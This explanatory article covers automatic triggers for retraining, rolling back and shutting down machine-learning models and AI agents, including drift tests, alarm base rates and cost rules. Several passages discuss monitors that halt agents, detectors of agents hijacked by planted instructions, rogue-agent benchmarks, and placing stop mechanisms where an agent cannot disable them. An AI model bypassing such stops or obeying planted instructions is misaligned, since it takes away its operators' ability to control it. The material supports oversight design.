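# Automatic triggers for retraining, rolling back and shutting down AI systems

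## What an automatic trigger consists of

An automatic trigger is a rule, set in advance by the operator of an AI system, that starts an action when a measured quantity meets a condition. The action may be to retrain the model on newer data, restore an earlier version, or shut the model down. Software engineers have long used such rules to restart servers and withdraw faulty updates. The rules are harder to apply to AI systems because a model can give wrong answers even when all the machines it runs on are working properly.

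A bank, for example, trains a card-fraud model on past payments that it knows were fraudulent or genuine. Each training run produces a model version, a fixed set of numbers that turns the details of a payment into a risk score. When the bank deploys a version, it runs that version on live payments and acts on the scores. In the system described in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), investigators check the payments that raise alerts, and their verdicts become training data for the next model.

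Every version of a model eventually stops working well. In fraud detection, for example, fraudsters change their methods, and according to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) they also retry old ones now and then to see whether the bank still catches them. Change over time in the data, or in the relation between the data and the correct answers, is called drift. The correct answers also arrive late. Investigators supply some, but others come only when a cardholder disputes a charge.

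### The five parts

A complete trigger has a signal, a condition, an action, someone who can override it and a way to undo the action. In an invented example for the bank, the signal is the share of payments that the model blocks, and the condition is that this share exceeds 2% in three of the last five minutes. The action is to route all payments to the previous model version. The duty manager in fraud operations can cancel the action or start it by hand, and can undo it by redeploying the newer version, which the bank has kept.

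The signal is the hardest part of a trigger to get right. The bank wants to measure the fraud that its model misses, but it can do so only once the labels arrive. In consumer credit, this takes 12 to 36 months because the loans must first mature, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). Signals that need no labels are available immediately but are easier to misread. A real wave of fraud would also sharply raise the share of blocked payments, and the hypothetical trigger would then withdraw a model that was working correctly. For retraining, Google Cloud lists several possible signals, including the calendar, the arrival of new data, a drop in performance and a shift in the data's statistics. For an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients or payment services, the signal is often a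 second model's verdict on the agent's actions.

The condition turns the signal into a yes or a no. AWS's *Alarm evaluation*, part of the manual for the monitoring service CloudWatch, explains that engineers set the threshold, the period (how much time makes up one data point), the number of recent data points to consider, and how many of those must breach the threshold. "Three of the last five minutes" is one such condition. If the bank instead required three out of three ten-minute periods to breach the threshold, a single odd minute would rarely matter, but a broken model could run for half an hour before anything happened.

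An automatic trigger also needs a rule for what happens when its signal stops arriving. AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* gives four options: count the missing data as good, count it as bad, keep the alarm in its current state, or report that there is too little data to tell. For a rollback alarm on a signal that normally never pauses, AWS suggests counting missing data as bad, since the gap may itself indicate a fault. It advises against this setting for alarms that stop or restart a server, because reporting can lapse while the server is healthy. The right setting therefore depends on the action as well as the signal. According to the same manual, CloudWatch may also re-evaluate the last data points after a signal stops and run the action a second time. If the action is to roll back one version, the bank could end up two versions back.

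A trigger can fire without an override or a way to undo its action, so both are easy to leave out. OpenAI has a system that can halt an agent's conversation when the agent's actions seem to depart from the user's instructions, but its documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, states that developers have no general way to resume a conversation after such a stop. It also matters that the agent does not have the override. Stephen Bigelow, writing for the trade publication TechTarget, advises companies to build the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning loop so that the agent cannot bypass or disable it.

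### What each action changes

Retraining makes a new version from new data. It is the slowest action to take effect, because the bank has to gather labelled payments, train on them and test the result before anything changes for its customers. Brower-Sinning, in *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models*, a post from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes manual retraining as effective but slow and costly. Automatic pipelines are faster, but they typically refit the old model to new data without any check on why it was failing, and Brower-Sinning argues that this leads to a wider range of future errors. The bank can reverse a retraining if it has kept the earlier version.

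Going back to that earlier version is a rollback. Nothing needs training, so the change can take effect as quickly as the bank can redirect its traffic, and the bank can reverse it just as quickly. What it gets back, though, is an old model with its old blind spots. If the newer version existed to catch a new kind of fraud, the restored one will probably miss it, and fraudsters who retry old methods will find out. (Engineers who work with agents also use "rollback" for undoing the changes an agent made to files or databases. That is a different operation, and restoring an earlier model does not perform it.)

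Shutdown leaves no version in service. It can be very fast. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal stop system blocks further model output within 35 seconds of the instruction to stop a job. Restarting can take far longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused work on its research clusters after a security incident in summer 2026, then reviewed the paused jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. A significant number were still waiting when OpenAI published the account on 18 August.

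Somebody can switch a model back on after a shutdown, but the consequences of the shutdown may be irreversible. With the fraud model off, the bank must let every payment through unchecked, refuse them all, or fall back on a simpler set of fixed rules. Engineers call the condition in which a stopped system does least harm its safe state. For a fraud model, that is very likely the fixed rules, which the bank has to prepare beforehand. A shutdown also does not undo what the system has already done. OpenAI warns developers that its monitor runs alongside the agent rather than ahead of it, so an action may already be complete when the monitor raises a concern, and halting the conversation does not reverse it.

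Shutdowns also differ in how much they stop. Bigelow distinguishes a hard stop, which cuts an agent's network connections and revokes its credentials, from a quarantine, which suspends one session or queue and leaves the rest running. A false alarm therefore disrupts much less if it triggers a quarantine than if it triggers a hard stop.

### How much is left to a person

The least automated triggers only send an alert, and nothing else happens until a person acts. Under a default-stop rule, the activity must pause unless someone shows within a set time that the alert was false. OpenAI's research teams work under such a rule, with a limit of 30 minutes for the most serious alerts. The most automated triggers act with no person involved, as Bigelow's "circuit breakers" do when an agent exceeds a spending or rate limit.

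Alerts, default-stop rules and full automation differ in what happens when nobody answers a page. If the system only sends an alert, the activity continues. Under a default-stop rule, the activity should stop when the time to respond runs out, but that still depends on how the operator carries out the rule. OpenAI's wording, for example, is that the teams "are expected to pause the activity", which leaves the pausing to people. Full automation stops the activity before anyone is paged.

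The same monitor can run at more than one degree of automation. OpenAI's misalignment monitoring stops a conversation automatically when the developer's software preserves the conversation's context in certain ways that let the system recognise a continuation. For other requests through the same interface, it can only send an alert. OpenAI's account of its work on long-running models describes a monitor that pauses the session and then asks the user to review it. AWS's *MLPERF06-BP03 Evaluate data drift* recommends notifying people when drift exceeds a threshold and starting the retraining pipeline automatically when it exceeds a critical threshold.

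### False alarms and missed alarms

Every trigger can raise a false alarm, which starts an unnecessary action, or miss a case where action was needed. For monitors of language models, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the probability that the monitor flags a safe sequence at some step, and the missed-detection risk as the probability that it never flags an unsafe sequence. Making a monitor more sensitive lowers the risk of a missed detection but raises the risk of a false alarm.

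When an alarm goes off, an operator most wants to know how likely it is to be real. That depends on how common the danger is, as well as on the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose 10 of a million agent sessions are dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would raise 9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real.

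The general formula, with π for the share of sessions that are dangerous, is

share of alarms that are real = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

Because π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Raising the detection rate in the invented case from 90% to 100% therefore barely helps, giving 10 real alarms in 1,010. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth gives 9 in 109. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is what limits the usefulness of software that looks for break-ins on computer networks.

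Recent measurements on AI agents support his point. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls for signs that planted instructions have taken it over. One detector scored 0.879 on a standard measure of ranking ability, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But if 2% of sessions were under attack, only 7.6% of its alerts would be real, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Changing the proportion of harmless sessions that look suspicious varied that share from 3.9% to 11.7%. In the eleven published evaluations that the paper audits, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, which hides the problem almost completely.

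*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows the same effect in a single detector of failed agent runs. Nearly all of the detector's flags were correct on test data in which 87% of the runs had failed. The share of correct flags is expected to fall to a quarter if 5% of runs fail, and to 6% if 1% of runs fail.

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go rogue partway through a task, reports a more encouraging result. Its better monitor, a language model acting as judge, caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Because 8.1% of the runs in the test were rogue, about 60% of the monitor's alerts were real. *StepShield* calls that 8.1% rate realistic, but it seems high for most businesses. At the invented case's rate of one in 100,000, the same monitor would raise nearly 5,900 false alarms for each real one. The invented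 case was generous in assuming a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%.

### When acting on an alarm pays

A low share of real alarms does not by itself make a trigger useless. People leave buildings for fire alarms that are mostly false, because leaving is cheap and fires are not. The same reasoning gives an exact rule. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C the cost of acting when there was no need, and H the harm that the action averts when the alarm is real, after subtracting whatever the action itself costs in that case. Acting on the alarm wastes C with probability 1 − p, an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Ignoring it forfeits H with probability p, an expected loss of pH. Acting is the better choice when

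pH > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(C + H).

In the invented case, p is 9/1,009, so the condition holds only if H is more than about 111 times C. If a needless stop wastes one dollar's worth of work, the expected harm from a dangerous session must be more than about 111 dollars. The threshold is about 12 times C for the detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested at a 2% attack rate. For StepShield's better monitor, on its own test set, it is about two thirds of C, so stopping would be worthwhile even if H were somewhat smaller than C.

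Doctors have used this rule for decades to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, in which the threshold is the probability of illness at which treating and not treating have the same expected value. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which equals C/(C + H) when C is the harm of needless treatment and H is the benefit of needed treatment.

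The rule depends on accurate values for p, H and C. A monitor's raw score can't simply be used as p. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, a threshold can be set directly from the costs only when the model is calibrated, meaning that about a fifth of the cases it scores at 0.2 turn out to be real. (The documentation's worked example, in which a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm, puts the threshold at 1/5, but the formula gives 1/6.) H is harder to estimate than p because nobody has good figures for the cost of a disaster that has not happened yet. C depends on the action, so an alarm that justifies suspending one session may be far too weak to justify shutting down the whole service.

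A trigger can also have options between acting on a signal and ignoring it. When intrusions are rare, responding to every signal is expensive and responding to none makes the detector pointless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times. In the 1980 version of medicine's threshold model, which *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* summarises, the doctor does nothing below one probability of disease, treats at once above a higher one, and orders a test in between.

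For a trigger, the test is having a person look at the alarm. Suppose a check costs K and always gives the right answer. Checking first is then better than acting at once when K is less than (1 − p)C, and better than ignoring the alarm when K is less than pH. In the invented case, someone has to look at about 112 alarms to find each real one, which is still worthwhile if a check takes a minute and a needless stop ruins an afternoon's work. This calculation leaves out the harm done during the check. An agent that is copying out a customer database keeps copying while the person looks, and the more harm it can do in those minutes, the stronger the case for pausing it first and checking afterwards.

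## When to retrain: schedules, thresholds and drift tests

Operators mostly use four kinds of trigger to start retraining. A fixed schedule starts it at regular intervals, regardless of how well the model is performing. An error threshold starts it when the model's recent errors exceed a set limit. A drift test starts it when recent data differ from earlier data by more than chance would explain. A cost-based rule starts it when a new model would probably save more than it costs to make.

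In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) include in the cost of retraining both computing time and the work of the experts who collect and clean the data and deploy the result. They also note that deploying a new model generally carries extra risk. An operator can therefore retrain too often as well as too rarely.

### A fixed schedule

Suppose the bank retrains its fraud model on the first of every month. The bank needs no labels or tuned threshold to decide when to start, and an unusual week of data cannot trigger an unnecessary retraining. But if fraudsters change their methods on the 2nd, the bank runs an outdated model for four weeks. In a year when fraud changes little, it still pays for twelve retrainings it may not need.

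The bank also has to choose which data to train on. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes a sliding window, which keeps only the newest data, from full-history retraining, which uses everything collected so far. With a sliding window, the bank's model would gradually lose the old fraud methods that fraudsters like to retry, but a new method would be only a tiny part of the full history.

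Another choice is whether to keep the model's settings, such as the size of its decision trees. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) recomputes these settings for each new batch of data. Many automatic pipelines skip this step, which is one of the shortcuts Brower-Sinning objects to.

### An error threshold over a rolling window

With an error threshold, the operator tracks the fraction of the model's last w predictions that were wrong. Retraining starts when this fraction exceeds a threshold θ, though choosing w and θ is difficult.

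Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, used such a trigger in a large comparison of retraining methods. In the simulated data, the model was wrong about 23.8% of the time before any drift, and Dasari set θ at 27% and w at 200. That sounds safely above normal, but an average of 200 predictions is noisy. If the errors are independent, its standard deviation is

√(0.238 × 0.762 / 200) ≈ 0.030,

or 3 percentage points. The threshold is therefore barely one standard deviation above the normal level, and the average would exceed it about one time in eight with nothing wrong. Chance alone would almost never push the average past 35%. A threshold that high would still catch a sudden doubling of the error rate after about 100 predictions, compared with about 30 for the lower one.

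The larger problem is that the bank can count only the mistakes it knows about. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), common error-based drift detectors have the same limitation, since they compute their statistics only on cases whose labels have arrived. If the delay is unrelated to the model's decisions or the correct answers, the measured error rate is merely out of date. The bank's error rate is probably also biased, because cardholders can dispute only the payments that the model let through. The bank could correct for this by having investigators check a random sample of all payments, but their time is expensive.

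The faster the drift, the less label delay is tolerable. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the label delay by the time the drift takes. It treats a ratio of 0.25 as safe, because the label arrives before a new pattern has replaced the one behind the prediction. At a ratio of 1, the labels reflect a mixture of old and new patterns, and at 2, the old pattern has disappeared before its labels arrive. For example, if a new fraud method takes two months to spread and disputes take one month, the ratio is 0.5, but if the method spreads overnight, any realistic delay is too long.

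Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, measured how much late labels delay an alarm. They built a simulator from a mental health survey of technology workers and tested a classifier that predicts who seeks treatment. Over 20 steps of about 1.7 days each, they weakened the link between seeking treatment and how much a person's condition interferes with work to half its original strength. The classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

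An alarm set to fire when precision dropped by more than 5 points first fired at step 6 if the labels arrived immediately, and at step 10 if they took a week. If they took a month, it did not fire within the simulation's 20 steps. Based on the simulation's timing, it would have fired at step 24, about 40 days after the start, when the labels for step 6 arrived. Lafrance and colleagues consider a delay of a year the most realistic for this kind of outcome.

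### Testing the inputs for drift

The inputs are available immediately, so many operators test those instead. Banks widely use the population stability index, or PSI. The bank sorts the values of an input into bins and compares each bin's share of the data at training time, pᵢ, with its share now, qᵢ:

PSI = sum over all bins of (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

Suppose half of all payments were under $50 when the bank trained its model, and 70% are under $50 now. With two bins, the index is

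(0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17.

The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so the index rises whether a bin grows or shrinks. A value below 0.1 customarily means no substantial change, one from 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and one above 0.25 a substantial change (*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, 2023). The bank's 0.17 therefore indicates a small change. An operator could have the system alert a person at 0.1 and start retraining at 0.25, in line with AWS's advice to use two thresholds.

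These marks ignore sample size. If the bank had looked at only 20 payments, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur by chance about 12% of the time. With 2,000 payments, chance would practically never produce a 70/30 split. Using more bins makes a high index more likely to occur by chance. With ten equal bins and 100 payments, the index has about a one-in-three chance of exceeding 0.1 when nothing has changed, according to a standard chi-square approximation.

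Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objected that banks used the fixed thresholds without considering how often they lead to false or missed alarms. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) reports that these thresholds prompt model rebuilds too often in small samples and not often enough in large ones.

Even with a threshold adjusted for sample size, the bank would learn only that its inputs had changed, not whether the model had got worse. Statisticians write the joint distribution of inputs x and correct answers y as P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x). The PSI measures a change in P(x), the mix of cases the model receives. A change in P(y | x) means that the same inputs now have different correct answers. If the bank gains many young customers who make small payments, P(x) changes a lot, but the model may be just as good at spotting fraud.

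Dasari found that 190 of the 428 inputs in a public set of 590,000 card transactions had shifted clearly between the earlier and later halves, but the model showed no consistent loss of accuracy. A bank that retrained whenever an input that looked important shifted would have retrained often for little gain.

The simulation by Lafrance and colleagues shows the opposite failure. They changed only P(y | x), so precision fell while the inputs stayed the same. They tried three kinds of input monitor, and none gave a reliable alarm, which was inevitable because the inputs didn't change. One monitor, which looked for the largest shift among 22 inputs, crossed its alert threshold in many of the steps, but it began doing so at step 2, when precision was still normal. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites benchmark results showing that, more generally,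 a detector without labels can find a change in P(y | x) only if the inputs also change.

Another way around late labels is to estimate the model's accuracy from its own confidence, if the model is calibrated. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a widely used open-source method that does this, and explains that concept drift also ruins the calibration. The model's average confidence may be 90% when only 70% of its predictions are right. The estimate is then typically too high during drift, when the bank most needs it to be accurate.

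### Testing the errors for drift with ADWIN

A drift test can also run on the model's errors if labels are available. The best-known method is ADWIN ("adaptive windowing"), which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* so that programmers would no longer have to guess a suitable window length.

ADWIN keeps a window of recent values, here the 0s and 1s that record right and wrong predictions. It splits the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁ values, compares the two averages, and repeats this for different split points. If the averages differ by at least ε at any split, it reports a change and drops the older data. In the basic version of the method,

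ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

The operator chooses δ, which limits the probability of a false alarm. A smaller δ raises ε, so the averages must differ more before the test signals drift. More data in both parts lowers ε because the averages become more precise. The n inside the logarithm compensates for testing many split points, since each one adds a chance of a false alarm.

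Dasari set δ to 0.002 and the window size to 500. If the window splits into two halves of 250, then m is 125 and ε is about 0.235, so the test detects drift only if the error rate is about 23.5 percentage points higher in the newer half than in the older half. An abrupt rise from 24% to 51% is large enough. But if the same rise is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, the two halves of a 500-step window differ by only about 7 points, and the test misses the drift even though it makes the model worthless.

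If the window were longer and held 2,000 steps from before the gradual drift plus the 1,000 steps of the drift, the error rate in the last 500 steps would be about 19 points higher than in the rest. The bound at that split is about 14 points, so ADWIN would fire. Bifet and Gavaldà designed the window to grow when the data are stable. If Dasari's 500 is an upper limit on the window, it greatly reduces ADWIN's ability to detect slow changes.

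### Weighing the cost of retraining

A drift test can show that something has changed, but not that retraining is worth the money. Cost-based rules apply the reasoning behind C/(C + H) to a series of decisions, where each retraining also affects how much the next one can achieve.

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) introduced a method called CARA, which compares the cost of retraining with a "staleness cost", the extra mistakes that come from keeping the old model. On real data, one version of CARA was about as accurate as ADWIN and another standard drift detector, and retrained less often.

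Regol and colleagues set the problem up more generally. Let c be the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one mistake and N the number of predictions in each period. They combine these into a single ratio, α = c/(eN), and look for the retraining dates that minimise

α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in all periods).

Suppose that retraining the fraud model costs $50,000, a mistake costs $5 on average, and the model classifies 100,000 payments a month. Then α is 50,000/500,000 = 0.1. Retraining pays for itself if the reductions in the monthly error rate add up to more than 10 percentage points, such as an error rate 2 points lower for more than five months.

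The bank can sometimes rule out frequent retraining before forecasting anything. Regol and colleagues prove that over T periods the best plan never includes more than T − √(α/L) retrainings, where L is the most that one more period of data can change a model's error rate. In the example, if L is 0.1 percentage points, the bank should retrain at most 12 − √(0.1/0.001) = 2 times in the year. If L is half that, it should not retrain at all that year.

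To choose the dates, the operator has to predict the error rate of models that do not exist yet. Regol and colleagues do this with a small regression fitted to the record of earlier models. It predicts a model's error rate from the date of its training data, the date of the data it will be used on, the time between those dates, and a summary of how much the data have shifted. Their method then forecasts the total future cost of retraining now and of keeping the old model. Because these forecasts are uncertain, the method compares the 95th percentile of each cost rather than the average, and retrains if the figure for retraining is lower.

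They tested the method on two synthetic datasets and five real ones, which covered electricity prices, flight delays, suspicious restaurant reviews, critics' game reviews and photographs of wild animals. For each dataset, they measured the total cost across a range of α values, from free retraining to retraining so expensive that it would not be worthwhile even with perfect foresight.

Their method had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets. CARA did slightly better on flight delays (2.275 against 2.287), despite the abstract's claim that the method "consistently outperforms existing baselines". The difference from CARA on the restaurant reviews was negligible. The clearest gain was on the animal photographs, where the method's cost was 3.05, compared with 3.74 for ADWIN and the 2.50 that a perfect forecaster would have achieved.

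On the electricity data, the new method adjusted how often it retrained to the cost of retraining, while ADWIN retrained once per trial on average regardless of that cost. When the retraining cost was high (α = 0.9), the new method retrained 0.1 times per trial on average and came within 0.01 of the lowest possible overall cost, while ADWIN's overall cost was about 20% higher. When the retraining cost was low (α = 0.1), the new method retrained too rarely. It retrained 2.5 times and reached 75% accuracy, whereas perfect foresight would have led to 5.6 retrainings and 83% accuracy.

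An operator needs good values for c and e to use any of this, and few have them. Regol and colleagues report that a wrong α did not hurt performance much in their tests. They also assume that every retraining takes effect in the period in which the operator orders it, so they leave out the problem of delay, which Dasari studied directly.

### Dasari's comparison

A new model takes time to train and deploy, and the old one keeps running until it is replaced. Dasari compared three retraining triggers (a schedule, an error threshold and the drift test ADWIN) with never retraining, in 3,933 runs that varied both this delay and the number of retrainings allowed. Each run allowed up to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and none could start while another was in progress. The delay was 11, 105 or 520 steps in the main experiments, with extra tests at 3 and 2,050 steps.

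The synthetic data consisted of streams of 10,000 cases, with drift starting at the midpoint. The correct answers changed abruptly in some streams, changed gradually over 1,000 steps in others, and switched back and forth every 1,000 steps in a third group. Dasari also added artificial drift to real records of consumer loans and of network traffic, some of it malicious.

The results depended most on what happened to the model between retrainings. When it was frozen, as many deployed models are, its accuracy on the synthetic data after the drift began was as follows.

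| Trigger | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| Error threshold | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| ADWIN | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Never retrain | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

The schedule performed clearly better under abrupt and gradual drift, and these leads remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Under recurring drift, the error threshold led the schedule by 4.1 points, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.14) and may be noise. There is a plausible reason for such a lead, since an error threshold tends to fire soon after each switch, whereas a schedule matches the switches only by luck.

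The schedule also performed best on the real data. On network traffic with abrupt drift, it scored 0.884, compared with 0.780 for the error threshold and 0.618 for ADWIN. The differences on the loan data were smaller. Dasari had only three versions of each real dataset, too few for the significance tests to be very informative.

When the model instead made a small update after every case, the choice of trigger hardly mattered, because these updates had already adapted the model by the time a trigger fired. On the synthetic data, the three triggers scored 0.771 or 0.772, and never retraining scored 0.774. None of the 54 paired comparisons showed a difference large enough to count under the criteria Dasari fixed in advance, compared with 44 of 54 for frozen models.

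#### Why the error threshold and ADWIN lost

The error threshold used up its retraining budget too early. With frozen models and the 11-step delay, it started an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift and none afterwards. The three budgets (5, 10 and 20) also average 11.7, so noise must have triggered every allowed retraining in practically every run. Accuracy after an abrupt drift was 0.493, almost the same as never retraining.

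Given the calculation above, this is expected from a threshold one standard deviation above normal. Luck also had a large effect. In an early set of runs with a budget of five retrainings, the same trigger with the same settings used all five before the drift on two random streams and all five after it on a third. Dasari doesn't report adjusting the 27% threshold for frozen models, whose normal error rate may well be higher than that of models that keep learning.

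With a retraining delay of 520 steps, the error threshold's accuracy after abrupt drift rose from 0.493 to 0.717. Each false alarm blocked further retraining for 520 steps, so on average only 3.7 retrainings happened before the drift, and 4.2 were left for afterwards. The same delay lowered the schedule's accuracy by less than a percentage point, to about 0.70. The error threshold was therefore at least as good as the schedule when its firing rate was limited. This makes Dasari's result better evidence against triggers without a rate limit than against error thresholds in general.

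An operator can get the same benefit without a slow pipeline by requiring a minimum interval between retrainings or by releasing the budget gradually. Some of the rules tested in *RCCDA* (2025) release it gradually. The budget grows by a fixed amount at each step, and a rise in the model's loss starts a retraining only if enough budget has accumulated. With 20 retrainings released evenly over 10,000 steps, false alarms could waste at most 10 of them before the midpoint.

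With gradual drift, ADWIN instead retrained too rarely. It used only 30% of its budget with frozen models, because a slow rise in errors seldom produces a sharp enough contrast within the window. With models that updated on every case, it averaged about one retraining per run. On the card transactions that Dasari rejected for the main study, however, ADWIN used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 test configurations. Only 3.5% of those transactions were fraudulent, and the errors were very uneven over time.

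#### How a delay can halve the schedule

The schedule also skips every other retraining if each one takes slightly longer than the interval between scheduled starts. The operator can check for this by comparing the two times. Suppose 20 retrainings are scheduled over 10,000 steps, one every 500 steps, and each takes 520 steps to train and deploy. The retraining that starts at step 500 finishes at step 1,020, so the system skips the one due at step 1,000. The next one starts at step 1,500 and blocks the one due at step 2,000. The operator gets about 10 new models instead of 20 because each retraining takes 20 steps too long.

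Nothing breaks when this happens, so the operator may not notice. Dasari advises keeping the total delay shorter than the interval. The operator could also postpone a blocked retraining instead of skipping it. Each retraining would then start as soon as the previous one finished, and the operator would get about 19 of the 20.

#### How far the results carry

The study is a single-author preprint that uses one simple linear model. A large neural network takes longer to train and may not tolerate constant small updates as well. The design also favors scheduled retraining in one respect. Each stream has a fixed number of retrainings and the drift begins exactly halfway through, so a schedule always has about half its retrainings left when the drift begins.

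For a bank, the most important assumption is that every label arrives immediately after the prediction. Dasari expects late labels to make the error threshold and ADWIN perform even worse. Late labels would also hurt the other methods, because scheduled retraining can only use labels that have arrived, and a model cannot update on a payment that nobody has disputed yet. The advice to rely on constant small updates is therefore least certain for fraud and credit, where labels take longest to arrive.

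### Where other studies disagree

*Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) found the opposite of Dasari's main result. It compared monthly retraining with retraining after a drift alarm, for models that forecast how much computing capacity a company's machines will need. Retraining after an alarm gave better forecasts with about half as many retrainings. The exception was one machine, where the alarm-driven model at first did no better than a model that was never retrained.

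Experiments by Regol and colleagues also give some evidence against retraining on a schedule. The stricter of their two ADWIN settings had a lower total cost on six of the seven datasets than the periodic version of CARA, which picks the best retraining interval from past data. Most of the differences were small, though, and periodic CARA had a clearly lower total cost on the flight-delay dataset.

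The disagreement probably arises because false alarms had different consequences in the two studies. In Dasari's runs, an early false alarm could use up the last retraining available. For Regol and colleagues, it added a fixed amount to the total cost, and the operator could still retrain later. How soon labels arrive also matters. A capacity forecast can be checked as soon as the forecast period ends, but fraud may take months to confirm, so an alarm based on forecast errors is far more useful than one based on confirmed fraud.

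For most frozen models, the safest starting point seems to be a schedule with an interval longer than the pipeline's delay, plus a rate-limited alarm that can bring the next retraining forward. Dasari suggests a similar combination for future work but did not test it. For the bank, the alarm should use errors from a random sample of payments that investigators check quickly. A high PSI would justify having someone look at the data, but not retraining.

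When an alarm comes promptly, there is very little data from after the change to train on. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) proposes a test of whether enough has arrived, and compares it with waiting for a fixed 128, 512 or 2,048 new cases. In one set of forecasts with a small neural network, the average squared error was 7.1 with the test, and 9.9, 23.9 and 11.0 with the fixed waits. For a model built from decision trees, 128 cases was the worst of the fixed waits and 2,048 the best, so a wait that works for one model may be wrong for another. Incremental updating gave the neural network an error of 413, which is another reason not to extend Dasari's finding about constant small updates beyond linear models.

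## How automatic retraining can make a model worse

Even a well-timed retraining can produce a model worse than the old one, because the pipeline fits the new model to recent data, which may be faulty. A software change may have broken the data, the old model's decisions may have distorted them, another model may have written them, or someone may have tampered with them. Operators guard against this with a promotion gate, a set of tests that the new model must pass before it replaces the old one, but the gate helps only if its test data are free of the fault.

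### Broken data

The programs that collect training data rely on assumptions about other systems, and engineers elsewhere in the company can break these assumptions without knowing it. At the bank, another team might start recording payment amounts in cents instead of dollars. Every new payment would then appear a hundred times larger than it was in the data for the next retraining.

Cloudflare (2025), which carries and protects traffic for many websites, described such a fault after an outage on 18 November 2025. Its bot-detection service uses a machine-learning model to score each request for signs that it comes from a program rather than a person. The model takes as input a "feature file", a list of the traits it uses. A database query rebuilt this file every few minutes, and the system then sent it to every machine in the network. Cloudflare's account describes no retraining, but automatic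 retraining uses live data in a similar way to update a model that handles live traffic.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see the details of some underlying tables. The query did not specify a database, so it began to return duplicate entries. The file grew past 200 features, the most the software on the machines could accept. (According to the account, the file doubled, but the model normally used about 60 features, so the file must have more than tripled.) The newer version of the software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites got error pages.

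The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. A badly retrained model is more likely to keep running with wrong outputs like this than to crash, and a trigger that watches for crashes would miss it.

The engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so each rebuild could produce either a good file or a bad one. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which led the staff to suspect an attack. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers' traffic first showed errors, but the team did not stop the rebuilds until 14:24. They tested an older file and had it running everywhere by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

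The team had to stop the rebuilds as well as restore the old file, because the next rebuild could have overwritten it within five minutes. An operator who rolls back a retrained model should likewise pause the retraining trigger, or the pipeline may produce the same bad model again.

Cloudflare plans to check files from its own systems as strictly as it checks input from users. The bank could do the same by comparing each new batch of training data with the previous one before training starts. The columns should match, there should be few duplicates, and the number of payments and the share of fraud should be within their usual ranges. The system also needs to handle a failed check safely. Cloudflare's software had a limit on the number of features, but it crashed when a file exceeded it. If it had rejected the file and kept the last good one, the only effect would have been that the model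 used a slightly old list.

### Feedback from the model's own decisions

A dataset of accurate records can still be misleading if the model influences which records exist. The bank's investigators check the payments that raise alerts, so most of the fraud they confirm is of kinds the model already flags.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyzed this effect with an urn of colored balls. One police officer covers two areas, A and B. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every day, the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, he or she adds another ball of the same color. The model imitates a program that sends patrols where the records show the most crime and then retrains on what the patrols find.

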